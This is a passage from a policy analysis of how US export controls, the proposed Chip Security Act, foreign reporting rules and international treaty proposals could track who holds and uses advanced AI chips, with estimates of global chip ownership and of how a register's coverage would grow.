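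These reports record both custody and location, and they name the ultimate parent from the start. The article's list of their contents doesn't include serial numbers, so BIS could use the reports to add up the chips an American company had bought for Malaysia, but not to tell whether the chips in a particular rack were among them. On this account of the rule, the buyer also doesn't have to file a matching report, so a supplier's mistake could go unnoticed.

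The rule gives BIS monthly reports of sales, but it also abolished the Data Center Validated End User programme, whose twice-yearly reports were one of BIS's few sources of inventories from data centres themselves.

### Corporate control and place

Together, the two controls need several facts about the same chips. The table applies them to a new delivery of 1,000 H100s.

| Data centre | Tenants | New licence needed? | What decides it |
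|---|---|---|---|
| An Irish company's, in Ireland | Irish firms | No | Neither control applies |
| An Irish company's, in Ireland | A Chinese company renting 800 chips | Yes | The tenant's headquarters |
| A Malaysian company's, in Malaysia | Malaysian firms | Yes | The country |
| An American company's, in Malaysia | Malaysian firms | No, if the supplier files monthly reports | The operator's ultimate parent |
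| An American company's, in Malaysia | A Chinese company renting 800 chips | Yes | The tenant's headquarters |
| An American company's, in Oregon | A Chinese company renting 800 chips | No | The country |

The worldwide control does not cover the Oregon case, even though the rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from using American chips. The National Law Review explains that the control applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, and a chip that is still in the United States has not been exported. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required the American cloud company to identify this customer.

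A custody record that included ultimate parents would distinguish the American operator in Malaysia from the Malaysian one. It would not distinguish the Malaysian company's data centre in Malaysia from one it ran in Ireland, where the five-country control doesn't apply. A location record would distinguish those two sites but not the two operators in Malaysia. Neither record would identify the Chinese tenant, so an official needs a tenant record as well.

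However, the official does not need an address to apply any of these tests. They need only the country and information about which data centres are linked, which an operator could provide without giving addresses. A custody register with an added country field would therefore contain most of what the five-country control requires. Enforcing the control would be harder, because a smuggler would record the wrong country in the register.

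BIS appears to use the country partly as a substitute for custody evidence that it can't obtain or doesn't trust. When it decides on licences for the five countries, it considers how good their export controls are and how well they cooperate with American investigators. If officials could reliably check who had every chip and who was renting it, they would have less reason to treat all Malaysian buyers as risky. The exception for American companies fits this explanation, since BIS can question an American parent much more easily than a foreign one. But local staff at a company with an American parent could still steal or divert chips, and the monthly reports would not reveal either.

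### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS can't see who logs in to a data centre in Jakarta. It depends on the data centre to check its customers and on the chip seller to obtain the results, and both earn money from the sale. A tenant can also deceive an honest operator by using a nominee owner, who would pass most checks of company records.

The main reply is that a data centre usually wants more chips. One that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) catches hiding a Chinese tenant may lose access to the next generation of hardware, which could ruin a cloud company. BIS also threatens import restrictions and stricter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. These threats should work fairly well against a large operator that plans to grow, but poorly against a company that wants no more chips.

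The system is also weakened by timing, because a seller makes its inquiries before delivery, but a tenant can arrive, grow or change owners at any time afterwards. The operator must then apply for a licence on its own initiative. Failing to apply is an offence, but BIS gets no regular report that would show the change. An annual declaration of large tenants, which an auditor could compare with bills and account records, would help BIS notice these changes.

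### How much work does it create?

The burden also falls on many companies without Chinese tenants. A server builder selling to a data centre in Norway has to ask about the data centre's customers even if none is Chinese, because it needs evidence of that. Holland & Knight expect a significant new burden for chip designers, exporters, data-centre operators and cloud providers. WilmerHale point out that the worldwide control also has no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad.

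Confidentiality makes the checks harder. A cloud company may have promised not to disclose its customers, and its chip supplier may also do business with its competitors. The company could have innocent reasons for refusing to hand over its customer list, but under the rule a refusal counts against the sale unless the seller can resolve the doubt. An independent auditor could examine the list and tell the seller only whether covered companies exceeded the threshold. For this to work, BIS would have to accept the auditor's certificate as sufficient information, and it could insist on seeing the details if it suspected the certificate was false.

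Defenders of the rule can answer that without the presumption, a data centre with something to hide could easily evade the rule by staying silent. The threshold also spares operators whose only covered customers are small, although they have to check their customers well enough to know this. The cost should drop considerably after the first year, since a data centre can give the same screening records to several suppliers, but it would remain high for a small neocloud whose customers change every week.

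### Is it lawful, and can it apply to the past?

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS based its earlier advice on the point that a cloud provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The agency had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law. The bill has some support in both parties but has not become law.

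BIS now calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". Its legal case is strongest for new exports, because the rule attaches a condition to the shipment of a physical chip, and BIS already refuses shipments because of what buyers will do with the goods. The case is weaker for a foreign data centre that bought its chips without such a condition and now wants to accept a Chinese customer. The law firms that have published these doubts advise companies affected by the rule, so they have reason to look for weaknesses, but BIS's own past advice supports them here. Passing the Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the argument for the future.

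Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), wrote the rule and ordered its release, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. Such a division doesn't affect whether the rule is lawful, but divided agencies may enforce it less vigorously.

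The sharpest complaints are about how BIS treats past deployments. A rule from October 2023 already required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Many companies thought this meant chips that a Chinese company would buy or receive. BIS now says the rule always covered chips in other countries if a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. It tells companies that broke the rule to report themselves. The National Law Review criticises this reading as retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable".

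The older control can cover a rental that the new one does not, and vice versa. If a data centre has 600 H100s and one Chinese company rents 400, that company has 67% of the computing power, so the older control applies on BIS's reading. The new control does not, because the 400 chips total only 6.3 million TPP, well under its threshold. If a Chinese company rented 5,000 chips at a data centre with 20,000 H100s, it would have only 25% of the computing power but use 79 million TPP, so only the new control would apply.

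In BIS's defence, the 2023 rule always included the words "for an entity", which can naturally cover a purchase made on somebody else's behalf. It is harder to read a 50% test for remote users into those words, especially since BIS had not withdrawn its advice that renting out computing power was not an export. An operator that relied on that advice could reasonably object to a penalty. It might also no longer have the usage records to show whether a customer passed 50% in 2024, which is a practical reason to keep tenant records even where no current rule requires them.

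### What the tenant's name leaves out

Suppose all these checks work, and a tenant record correctly states that a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H100s in Frankfurt. Those chips total about 31.7 million TPP, so the operator would need a licence unless the retailer used them only for recommendations. The exemption depends on the workload, which the tenant record doesn't contain. The retailer could use the same chips to recommend products during the day and train a language model at night, under the same account and at the same price.

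The cloud company can see some signs of this without reading its customer's data. Ranking products for shoppers usually involves a very large number of small requests, which rise and fall with the number of people shopping. Training keeps the chips busy for long periods and moves large amounts of data between them. If the retailer's chips ran at full load all night while its website was almost empty, an auditor could reasonably ask what they were doing. But a recommender system also needs training, so the retailer would have an innocent explanation. To check this, the auditor would need job logs and perhaps the code, and the retailer could fairly object that these were trade secrets.

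The same problem arises with an ordinary tenant that develops AI for other companies. Suppose the Singapore start-up rents 1,000 H100s and trains one model for a local hospital and another for the Shanghai developer. Company A's bills show the chip-hours, and its logs may show two separate jobs, but neither shows who will receive the finished models. That information is in the start-up's contracts and in the files it sends out afterwards. An auditor could ask to see the contracts, but the start-up could leave one out, and it could easily copy and send a finished model without using the rented chips.

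## What must be reported under current law?

A law can require a company to keep a record, hand it over when an official asks, or send it in without being asked. An authority can build a register only if companies must send records in unasked, and for AI chips this is the rarest of the three duties. For example, the November 2026 rule on remote access requires chip sellers to collect evidence about a data centre's customers and show it to BIS on request, but monthly reports are due only for some sales to five countries.

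### What American exporters file and keep

Suppose a server builder in Texas ships 128 servers, containing 1,024 chips, to a distributor in Ireland. The builder must file an electronic declaration that gives the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the export category, the quantity and the value. The declaration doesn't list serial numbers, so an official can see that the distributor received 128 servers, but not which ones. If eight of them turned up in Shenzhen, the official would need the builder's sales records to connect them to this shipment.

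US export rules require the builder to keep those records for five years and produce them when BIS asks. The duty covers contracts, invoices and correspondence, and applies to anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part in an export. It can leave gaps in a custody record because the five years can run out while the chips are still in use, and because an Irish distributor with no American presence may fall outside the duty. BIS might then have to rely on the distributor's goodwill to learn who bought the servers next.

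BIS can also send an official to visit the buyer, either before it grants a licence or after the goods arrive. These end-use checks show who has the goods and where, but only for one shipment on one day. BIS may put a buyer it cannot check on the Unverified List, which makes it harder for that buyer to get American goods. Under a policy from October 2022, BIS starts the listing process if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days. If the obstruction continues for another 60 days after the listing, BIS starts moving the company to the Entity List, whose members generally cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence.

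The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. It would not require people who know of a diversion, such as warehouse workers, to report it. The rewards could be large, because civil penalties for export violations can reach twice the value of the transaction.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would go further than any of these duties, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version with Bill Foster. In June, Huizenga offered a full text of the act as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The version that Congress votes on may differ.

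Huizenga's text covers the advanced chips on the US export-control list, computers that contain them, and close equivalents, if the maker designed or marketed them for data centres. It excludes general-purpose processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered product exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.

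Supporters usually present this as a tracking law. Senator Elizabeth Warren, for instance, said that any chip leaving the United States should carry a tag showing which country it goes to, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill began that way. The Senate text that U.S. Congress published in 2025 would have required chips to have location verification within 180 days. Huizenga's text instead accepts several kinds of evidence:

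- regular on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved destination;
- regular company declarations that all the chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location checks through a trusted server;
- other methods, or combinations of methods, that the Secretary finds can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

A company declaration is evidence that the company still has its chips, but the definition doesn't require the company to state where they are. Only an American company, its subsidiary or a company that the Secretary considers reliable could use this method. The American company would have to certify that it continuously controlled the chips' operation, repair and disposal. The text is unclear about what a reliable foreign company would have to certify, because this condition mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries.

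The Secretary could also set different requirements for different regions and companies, for example by accepting custody evidence from companies the United States trusts and asking the rest for evidence of location. Microsoft might only have to declare its inventory in Ireland, while a little-known neocloud in Malaysia might have to connect its chips to a location check. The choice between the two kinds of evidence seems to have survived the negotiations, since Eastland describes the measure as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

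### When would a company have to report a missing chip?

According to Reuters' summary in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the bill would require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. Huizenga's text is weaker, since it says only that the Commerce Department's final rule "may include" a reporting requirement and lets the department decide which companies would have to report.

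If the department did include one, a company would have to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination, including when there was evidence of tampering. The company would have to report even if it had no reason to suspect a crime. A strict version could produce a report for every chip switched off for repairs, so the text requires the department to allow a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first. A longer period would spare BIS from an unmanageable number of reports but would also give a smuggler time to move the hardware.

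The trigger depends on the chip's location. A "destination of concern" is a country under a US arms embargo, or any other country the Secretary adds. A chip that stayed in Malaysia but passed to a company under Chinese control would not have gone to such a destination. On a plain reading, its new owner could therefore meet the main requirement with a truthful location signal.

### The register that BIS could build

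Huizenga's text would let the Secretary verify the ownership and location of exported chips, and keep a record of covered products that includes "the location and current end-user of each such product". The Secretary could require anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export of these products to supply the information. This part of the text matters most for custody, but it has attracted less attention than the tracking.

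That would give BIS clear authority to create something close to a register of exported AI chips. But BIS wouldn't have to use this authority, and it might not have the staff to do so. BIS would also need a reporting system for resales to keep the record up to date, and the text doesn't design one. The text also doesn't require the buyer to confirm the seller's report, or BIS to keep the names of earlier holders.

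"End-user" is also a poor substitute for "custodian". Export officials use the term to mean the party that finally receives and uses the goods. Like a register of operators, a record of end users might not show a sale if the seller keeps running the chips. BIS could fill this gap by also recording ownership, which the text allows it to verify.

Several kinds of chip would be missing. The text does not direct the Secretary to apply its requirements to chips inside the United States. A chip already abroad when the rule began would need a security mechanism only if someone later re-exported or transferred it, although the power to keep a record could apply to it sooner. The mechanism requirement also would not automatically apply to contract manufacturers such as TSMC. BIS could still ask manufacturers for information for the record, and would need to do so to get an independent count of new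 chips.

### From committee to the defence bill

The Chip Security Act has had bipartisan support throughout. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that Senate leaders would add it to their version along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. The House passed its version that month by 219 votes to 206, as MeriTalk reported, while the Senate's was stalled.

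Opposition came mostly from industry. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include NVIDIA, argued that the measures could harm American competitiveness and complicate export policy. In November, scrutiny of NVIDIA's dealings with Megaspeed strengthened the supporters' position. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

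On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Eastland's sources said that the bills had changed very little and that leaders might release the package within days. As of 4 December, Congress had neither published nor passed it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for about half a century, so the Act will probably become law, though the White House often seeks changes at this stage.

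Even then, new reports would not start soon. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, Huizenga's timetable would require a report to Congress by 29 July 2027, draft rules by 27 September and final rules by the end of that year. The Secretary could also waive requirements with 30 days' notice to Congress, but only after finding that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, conflicted with national security and left no adequate remedy under existing export law.

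Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans a bill for 2027 under which operators would need a licence to run advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. The licensing authority would then have to know who operated each chip, which is closer to a custody register than anything in the Chip Security Act.

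### The short life of cluster reporting

For a time, the United States required some holders of AI hardware to report it. Executive Order 14110 initially set the reporting threshold at 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster, defined as machines in a single data centre connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. That is roughly 50,000 H100 chips at their top speed for 8-bit numbers (about 1,979 trillion operations per second each), or about 100,000 at their 16-bit speed. A company with 40,000 H100s in each of two data centres would therefore not have had to report either cluster.

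In September 2024 BIS proposed turning the duty into quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The duty was the closest US law has come to requiring reports based on possession. It applied to chips on American soil, which the Chip Security Act would not cover, and a company had to report a large cluster even if no chip had crossed a border. But it would have covered only the largest sites, and reports of total computing power could not have identified individual chips.

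### Malaysia, Singapore, the European Union and China

Malaysia has announced a plan for disclosing GPU imports and power use. The two figures would let officials compare a company's imports with the number of chips it could be running, much as they did with Megaspeed. This works only if the figures are reported separately for each company, because a national total would hide gaps at individual companies. The plan would also need to cover domestic resales, since a company can get chips without importing them. Malaysia's existing export permits cover chips only when they leave or pass through the country.

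Singapore also requires permits to export listed strategic goods, but no publicly known rule requires anyone to report who holds AI chips inside the country. In 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud in a case that reportedly involved chips smuggled to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, as Transformer noted. To prove fraud, prosecutors must show that somebody lied, but with a custody register they might need to show only that a holder had failed to report a transfer.

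The European Union's energy-efficiency rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their owner, operator and municipality every year, along with other information. An AI data centre would reach that threshold with between 300 and 400 chips, so the rules cover far smaller sites than the American reporting requirement for computing clusters did. However, the reports describe buildings and their energy use, so they don't show how many AI chips are inside or who owns the chips.

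The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a general-purpose model has taken, or will take, more than 10^25 operations. The notice identifies the developer, but not the chips or the cloud company that supplied them. There is no publicly known EU-wide duty to register AI chips.

China has no publicly known register of AI chip holders either. Companies that run commercial data centres there need a telecommunications licence, which identifies the operator but not each chip. Chinese authorities may collect more information from state-owned companies without publishing it, so the lack of a public reporting rule is weak evidence about what they know.

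### The missing links

| Duty | Status in early December 2026 | What it makes visible | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export declaration | In force | Seller, buyer, destination | Serial numbers and later holders |
| US export record-keeping | In force | Seller and buyer, if BIS asks | Records older than five years; many foreign resales |
| US end-use check | In force | Holder and place on one day | Every other day, and most shipments |
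| US monthly reports for five countries | In force | Seller, buyer, ultimate parents, destination, known users | Later holders |
| US cluster reporting | Revoked in January 2025 | Holder and place of very large clusters | Smaller clusters and individual chips |
| Chip Security Act record | Not yet law, and optional for BIS | Place and current end user | Chips in the US; earlier holders |
| EU energy reporting | In force | Owner, operator and place of a data centre | The chips inside |
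| Malaysian disclosure plan | Announced | Imports and power use | Domestic resales, unless the plan covers them |

No government has announced a continuous record of every holder of an AI chip. In the Irish sale, the American export declaration names the distributor, but when the distributor sells the 128 servers to an Irish neocloud, nobody has to send either government a list of the chips. The neocloud's data centre may appear in the EU's energy reports, but those reports don't list its GPUs. Three years later, the neocloud sells the servers to a company in Poland. This sale needs no customs declaration because it takes place within the EU's single market, and a permitted re-export of this kind doesn't normally have to be reported to BIS. When the Polish company scraps the servers, they are counted by weight under European waste rules.

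Only the first of the three sales, therefore, produces a routine government record of who received the hardware, and that record lacks the chip numbers. Under the Chip Security Act, BIS could add the Polish company as the current end user if it chose to keep the record and somebody reported the resale. The record would show how the chips reached that company only if BIS also kept the distributor's and the neocloud's entries after they were out of date.

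## How much of the world's AI hardware could a register cover?

Since no government keeps a continuous record of who holds AI chips, a new register would start empty. Factories could enter each new chip as they make it, but the register would still lack the millions already sold. Holders would have to declare those chips, or officials would have to find them, and both get harder as the number of holders grows.

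### Who owns the chips already sold

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned computing power equal to about 5 million NVIDIA H100s at the end of 2025, roughly 25% of the world's total. That implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. This unit compares chips by how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second. The table divides this total among owners, using rounded figures.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share |
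|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | 9.2 million | 46% |
| CoreWeave, the largest neocloud | 850,000 | 4% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 550,000 | 3% |
| Chinese companies, leaving out smuggled chips | 1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | 3.4 million | 17% |

Seven American companies therefore owned about 78% of the computing power, and a register could cover that much with seven filings. Covering the last row would take far more work. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of this group, but thinks neoclouds may own most of its NVIDIA chips, and there are at least dozens of neoclouds. The group also includes government-backed projects and companies such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025. Sellers are probably wrong about where some of these chips are. If the median smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is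 right, smugglers have taken about a fifth of the group's computing power to China.

The estimates come mostly from company accounts. NVIDIA has said that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's spending on equipment. For CoreWeave, it relies partly on power capacity. CoreWeave reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, but a year later it reported only its capacity, which had grown to 850 megawatts, so Epoch AI worked out how many chips the extra power could run. As a check, it calculated that such a fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported.

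The totals are rough. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales data span a factor of about two, and the figures for Amazon's own chips are the least certain. Some of the error would shift several owners' totals in the same direction, so the ranking of owners is probably more reliable than the estimate of how many chips each one has.

Outsiders know much less about which buildings the chips are in than about who owns them. According to *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI can link 83% of the computing power to a named company or to Chinese buyers as a group, but its data on large sites cover only a minority of the world's stock. Customs records show roughly which countries the chips are in. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. For large companies that publish accounts, a custody record would therefore be easier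 to start than a record of addresses.

A list of the largest owners would leave out some of the most important users. In December 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Each used more than CoreWeave owned, but both rented nearly all the hardware they used.

The list would also go out of date quickly. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of Google-designed chips, and Epoch AI calculates that the 2026 deliveries could total about 600,000. Those chips would have the computing power of about 1.4 million H100s, enough to put Anthropic well above CoreWeave's 2025 total.

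### Declaring old chips, or finding them

The seven largest owners could declare their chips fairly quickly, since they already need lists of their servers for maintenance and accounting. CoreWeave would have to enter about 520,000 chip numbers, fewer than its total in H100 equivalents, because many of its chips are more powerful than an H100. Officials could compare each declaration with the sellers' invoices, but this check is limited, since NVIDIA's annual report gives only an estimate of its revenue from customers that buy through other firms.

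Small holders would need a reason to come forward. An authority could offer a period in which anyone could register old chips without explaining earlier paperwork. After the deadline, makers would refuse to repair unregistered chips and nobody could lawfully resell them. An honest university that had forgotten about a few servers would probably register them, but a company holding smuggled chips would have much more to lose by doing so.

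Officials would have to search for the rest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would combine supply-chain records and compulsory reports with power monitoring, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Officials would also have to count unsold chips. NVIDIA alone held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out.

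### How fast would the unregistered share fall?

Even without any declarations, the unregistered share would fall as new chips came to outnumber old ones. A simple model gives an idea of the speed. Set the world's computing power on the register's first day at 100 units, and let a fraction r of all chips retire each year:

Unregistered after t years = unregistered on the first day × (1 − r)^t

Registered this year = registered last year × (1 − r) + new chips

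The inputs are assumptions: the retirement rate r is 10%, every new chip enters the register, and makers sell 60 units a year. The figure of 60 is based on recent sales growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, the latest year would account for 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%, of everything ever sold.

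The table gives the unregistered share in three cases. In the second, the seven largest owners declare all their chips on the first day. In the third, sales keep growing 2.5-fold each year.

| Years after the start | Flat sales, no declarations | Flat sales, seven owners declare | Growing sales, no declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 22% | 100% |
| 1 | 60% | 13% | 38% |
| 2 | 42% | 9% | 14% |
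| 3 | 31% | 7% | 5% |
| 4 | 24% | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | 19% | 4% | Under 1% |

If sales are flat, seven declarations on the first day give about as much coverage as four and a half years of registering new chips. An authority that needs coverage quickly should therefore start with the large owners. The retirement rate matters less. The first column would end at 25% instead of 19% if no chips retired, and at 14% if a fifth retired every year.

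The third column is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it requires annual sales to grow almost a hundredfold in five years. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is already slowing, though the change is not statistically significant.

The unregistered share can also fall while the stock of old chips shrinks only slowly. In both cases without declarations, 59 of the original 100 units are still running and unregistered after five years. If the register had opened at the end of 2025, that would be almost 12 million H100-equivalents. The true number could be higher, because the model assumes that retired chips are destroyed, but some owners sell them. The 400 chips in the Tampa case were an old model, and their alleged buyers in China still wanted them.

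The most doubtful assumption is that every new chip enters the register. If 5% of new chips were never registered, the unregistered share would eventually settle at 5%. Most of those chips would probably come from countries that had refused to take part.

### Chips that China makes itself

A register without Huawei's chips would still cover nearly all of the world's new computing power. Huawei designs the most important AI chips made outside the American-led supply chain, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of NVIDIA's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

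But nearly all the missing chips would belong to China, the country American officials most want to know about. During 2025 Huawei overtook NVIDIA as China's main source of AI computing power on paper, though Epoch AI warns that real performance may differ. Official NVIDIA sales to China since 2022 amount to about 400,000 H100-equivalents. That leaves roughly 600,000 of the Chinese total in the table, mostly Huawei's, and the median estimate for smuggled chips adds another 660,000. American sellers' records could therefore link only about a quarter of China's computing power to a Chinese buyer.

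China has no duty to report its chips to a foreign register, so at present it doesn't need to hide any factories. Under a shared register, a plant might report only part of its output. Inspectors could check for this by comparing the plant's declared output with its purchases of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI considers this memory the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. As long as Huawei depends on imported memory, inspectors could use the foreign sellers' invoices to calculate the maximum number of chips it could have made. This check would become weaker as Chinese firms made more of their own memory.

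When a state refuses to disclose anything, other countries can still compare trade records. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the pattern consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. This matched reporting between countries didn't require a register, but it worked only because China published its import figures. A government that wanted to hide its imports could stop publishing them. Trade records also don't cover chips made and used within one country.

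### Three plans for covering rival states

The main proposals deal with a reluctant state in different ways.

| Plan | Who would join | Main check | What happens to a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The United States and its allies first | Chip numbers, chain of custody, random audits | It can't import the most advanced chips |
| Scher and Thiergart | Rival states that have made an agreement | Declarations, then inspectors who count the chips | Left open, since they deal only with verification |
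| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | A coalition led by the United States and China | Monitoring inside approved facilities | Sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of its AI development |

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would certify each country's rules for frontier AI. Countries without a certificate would lose access to new chips. Countries that must import AI chips, such as Brazil or Indonesia, would therefore have a strong reason to join. China would have much less reason, because American export controls already deny it the best chips and it is building its own chip industry. Belfield accepts that such institutions could take years or decades to build. In his related plan for a joint American and allied AI project, agreements with adversaries come in the last of five phases.

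Scher and Thiergart start by asking how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement. They also see an advantage in the export controls, which concentrate chips in fewer countries and so reduce the number of governments that must cooperate. The geographical estimates support this point, since they put 72% of the computing power in the United States and about 10% in China. An agreement between the two would therefore cover more than four-fifths of it.

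The third plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until someone can show how to do it safely. Owners could keep their chips, but any group of chips above the limit of 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, on the assumption that they could not otherwise reliably verify what the chips were computing. Later, tamper-resistant features in the chips might replace some inspections.

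Once a chip is in a guarded, monitored facility, inspectors can count it every day, and knowing the owner's name adds little. A custody record would still matter for chips that had not yet arrived, because it would show which company was supposed to deliver them.

The draft treaty would put these checks under an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. A technical body would coordinate the work, and both countries could also gather their own evidence. This matters because neither would trust a database that the other could edit. Two national registers might work better. Each government could give the other a sealed copy of its register, using the same technique as for sealed addresses, and open individual entries when an inspector asked for them. Neither side could then change an old entry without the other noticing, though a chip left out from the start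 would stay hidden.

### Why a treaty needs a more complete record

How much hardware a register must cover depends on how small a violation officials want to catch. The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit speed performs about 10^21 operations in a month. About 1,000 H100s, or 0.005% of the world's computing power, could therefore carry out a banned run in a month.

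The same arithmetic explains the limit of 16 chips. At that speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the threshold for the ban, but would pass the lower one in 18 days.

A domestic regulator usually looks for much larger runs. Belfield describes 10^26 operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, and reaching it in a month would take about 100,000 H100s, or 0.5% of the world's computing power. If a register covered 99.9% of the world's computing power, far more than any company register has managed, the 20,000 H100-equivalents left out could complete only a fifth of a 10^26 run in a month, but they would be enough for 20 runs at once of the kind the draft treaty bans.

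Rival governments can also cheat in ways that companies can't. A company that lies to its regulator risks a police search, and its suppliers, bank and staff may give evidence against it. A government could order the factory, the customs office and the data centre to file the same false numbers, and could refuse entry to anyone who wanted to check. Late discovery is also more harmful. If a hidden cluster is found after a year, a regulator can still fine its owner, but a treaty partner may by then face a rival with a system it promised not to build.

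How complete the register must be depends largely on where the treaty sets its threshold. If only the largest runs are dangerous, cheating will be hard to hide. Belfield calculates that by 2030 a frontier run could require tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. A treaty that covered only runs of that size could work even with a very incomplete register. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and because better algorithms keep making each chip more useful. Its ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that needed about 4 × 10^24 operations. Readers who think models of that size are harmless will also find the demand for near-perfect coverage excessive.

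### Sovereignty and concentrated power

Many countries buy AI chips partly to depend less on the United States. NVIDIA calls these purchases "sovereign AI". They made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, and the company says the main customers are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. All five countries have friendly relations with the United States, but if the American government ran the register, it would learn how many chips each project had and perhaps when expansion was planned.

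The draft treaty would require them to give up more. Inspectors would be present at their large data centres, possibly including military ones, under rules set by two foreign powers. The council could admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development, but it would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. That is reasonable for an emergency body, but it would do little to persuade India or France to obey it. The United States would object because the agreement would give up the American lead in AI and could leak sensitive information. The draft treaty acknowledges both problems but argues that the risk of human extinction outweighs them.

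Belfield's plan would instead concentrate power in the countries that make advanced chips. They would decide whose AI rules were good enough, and could favour their own companies. He draws on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons and asked the others not to acquire them. Many governments still resent that bargain, and a chip agreement that divided countries into suppliers and applicants would probably cause similar complaints. Giving importing countries votes in the agency and a guaranteed supply of chips would make the plan fairer, but the exporters would lose some of the control that made it attractive to them.

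Within each country, a register would also be easier to run if fewer owners held the chips, so the officials in charge would have a reason to welcome further concentration of ownership. If small owners had to meet the same reporting duties as Google, some would give up their chips and rent from Google instead.
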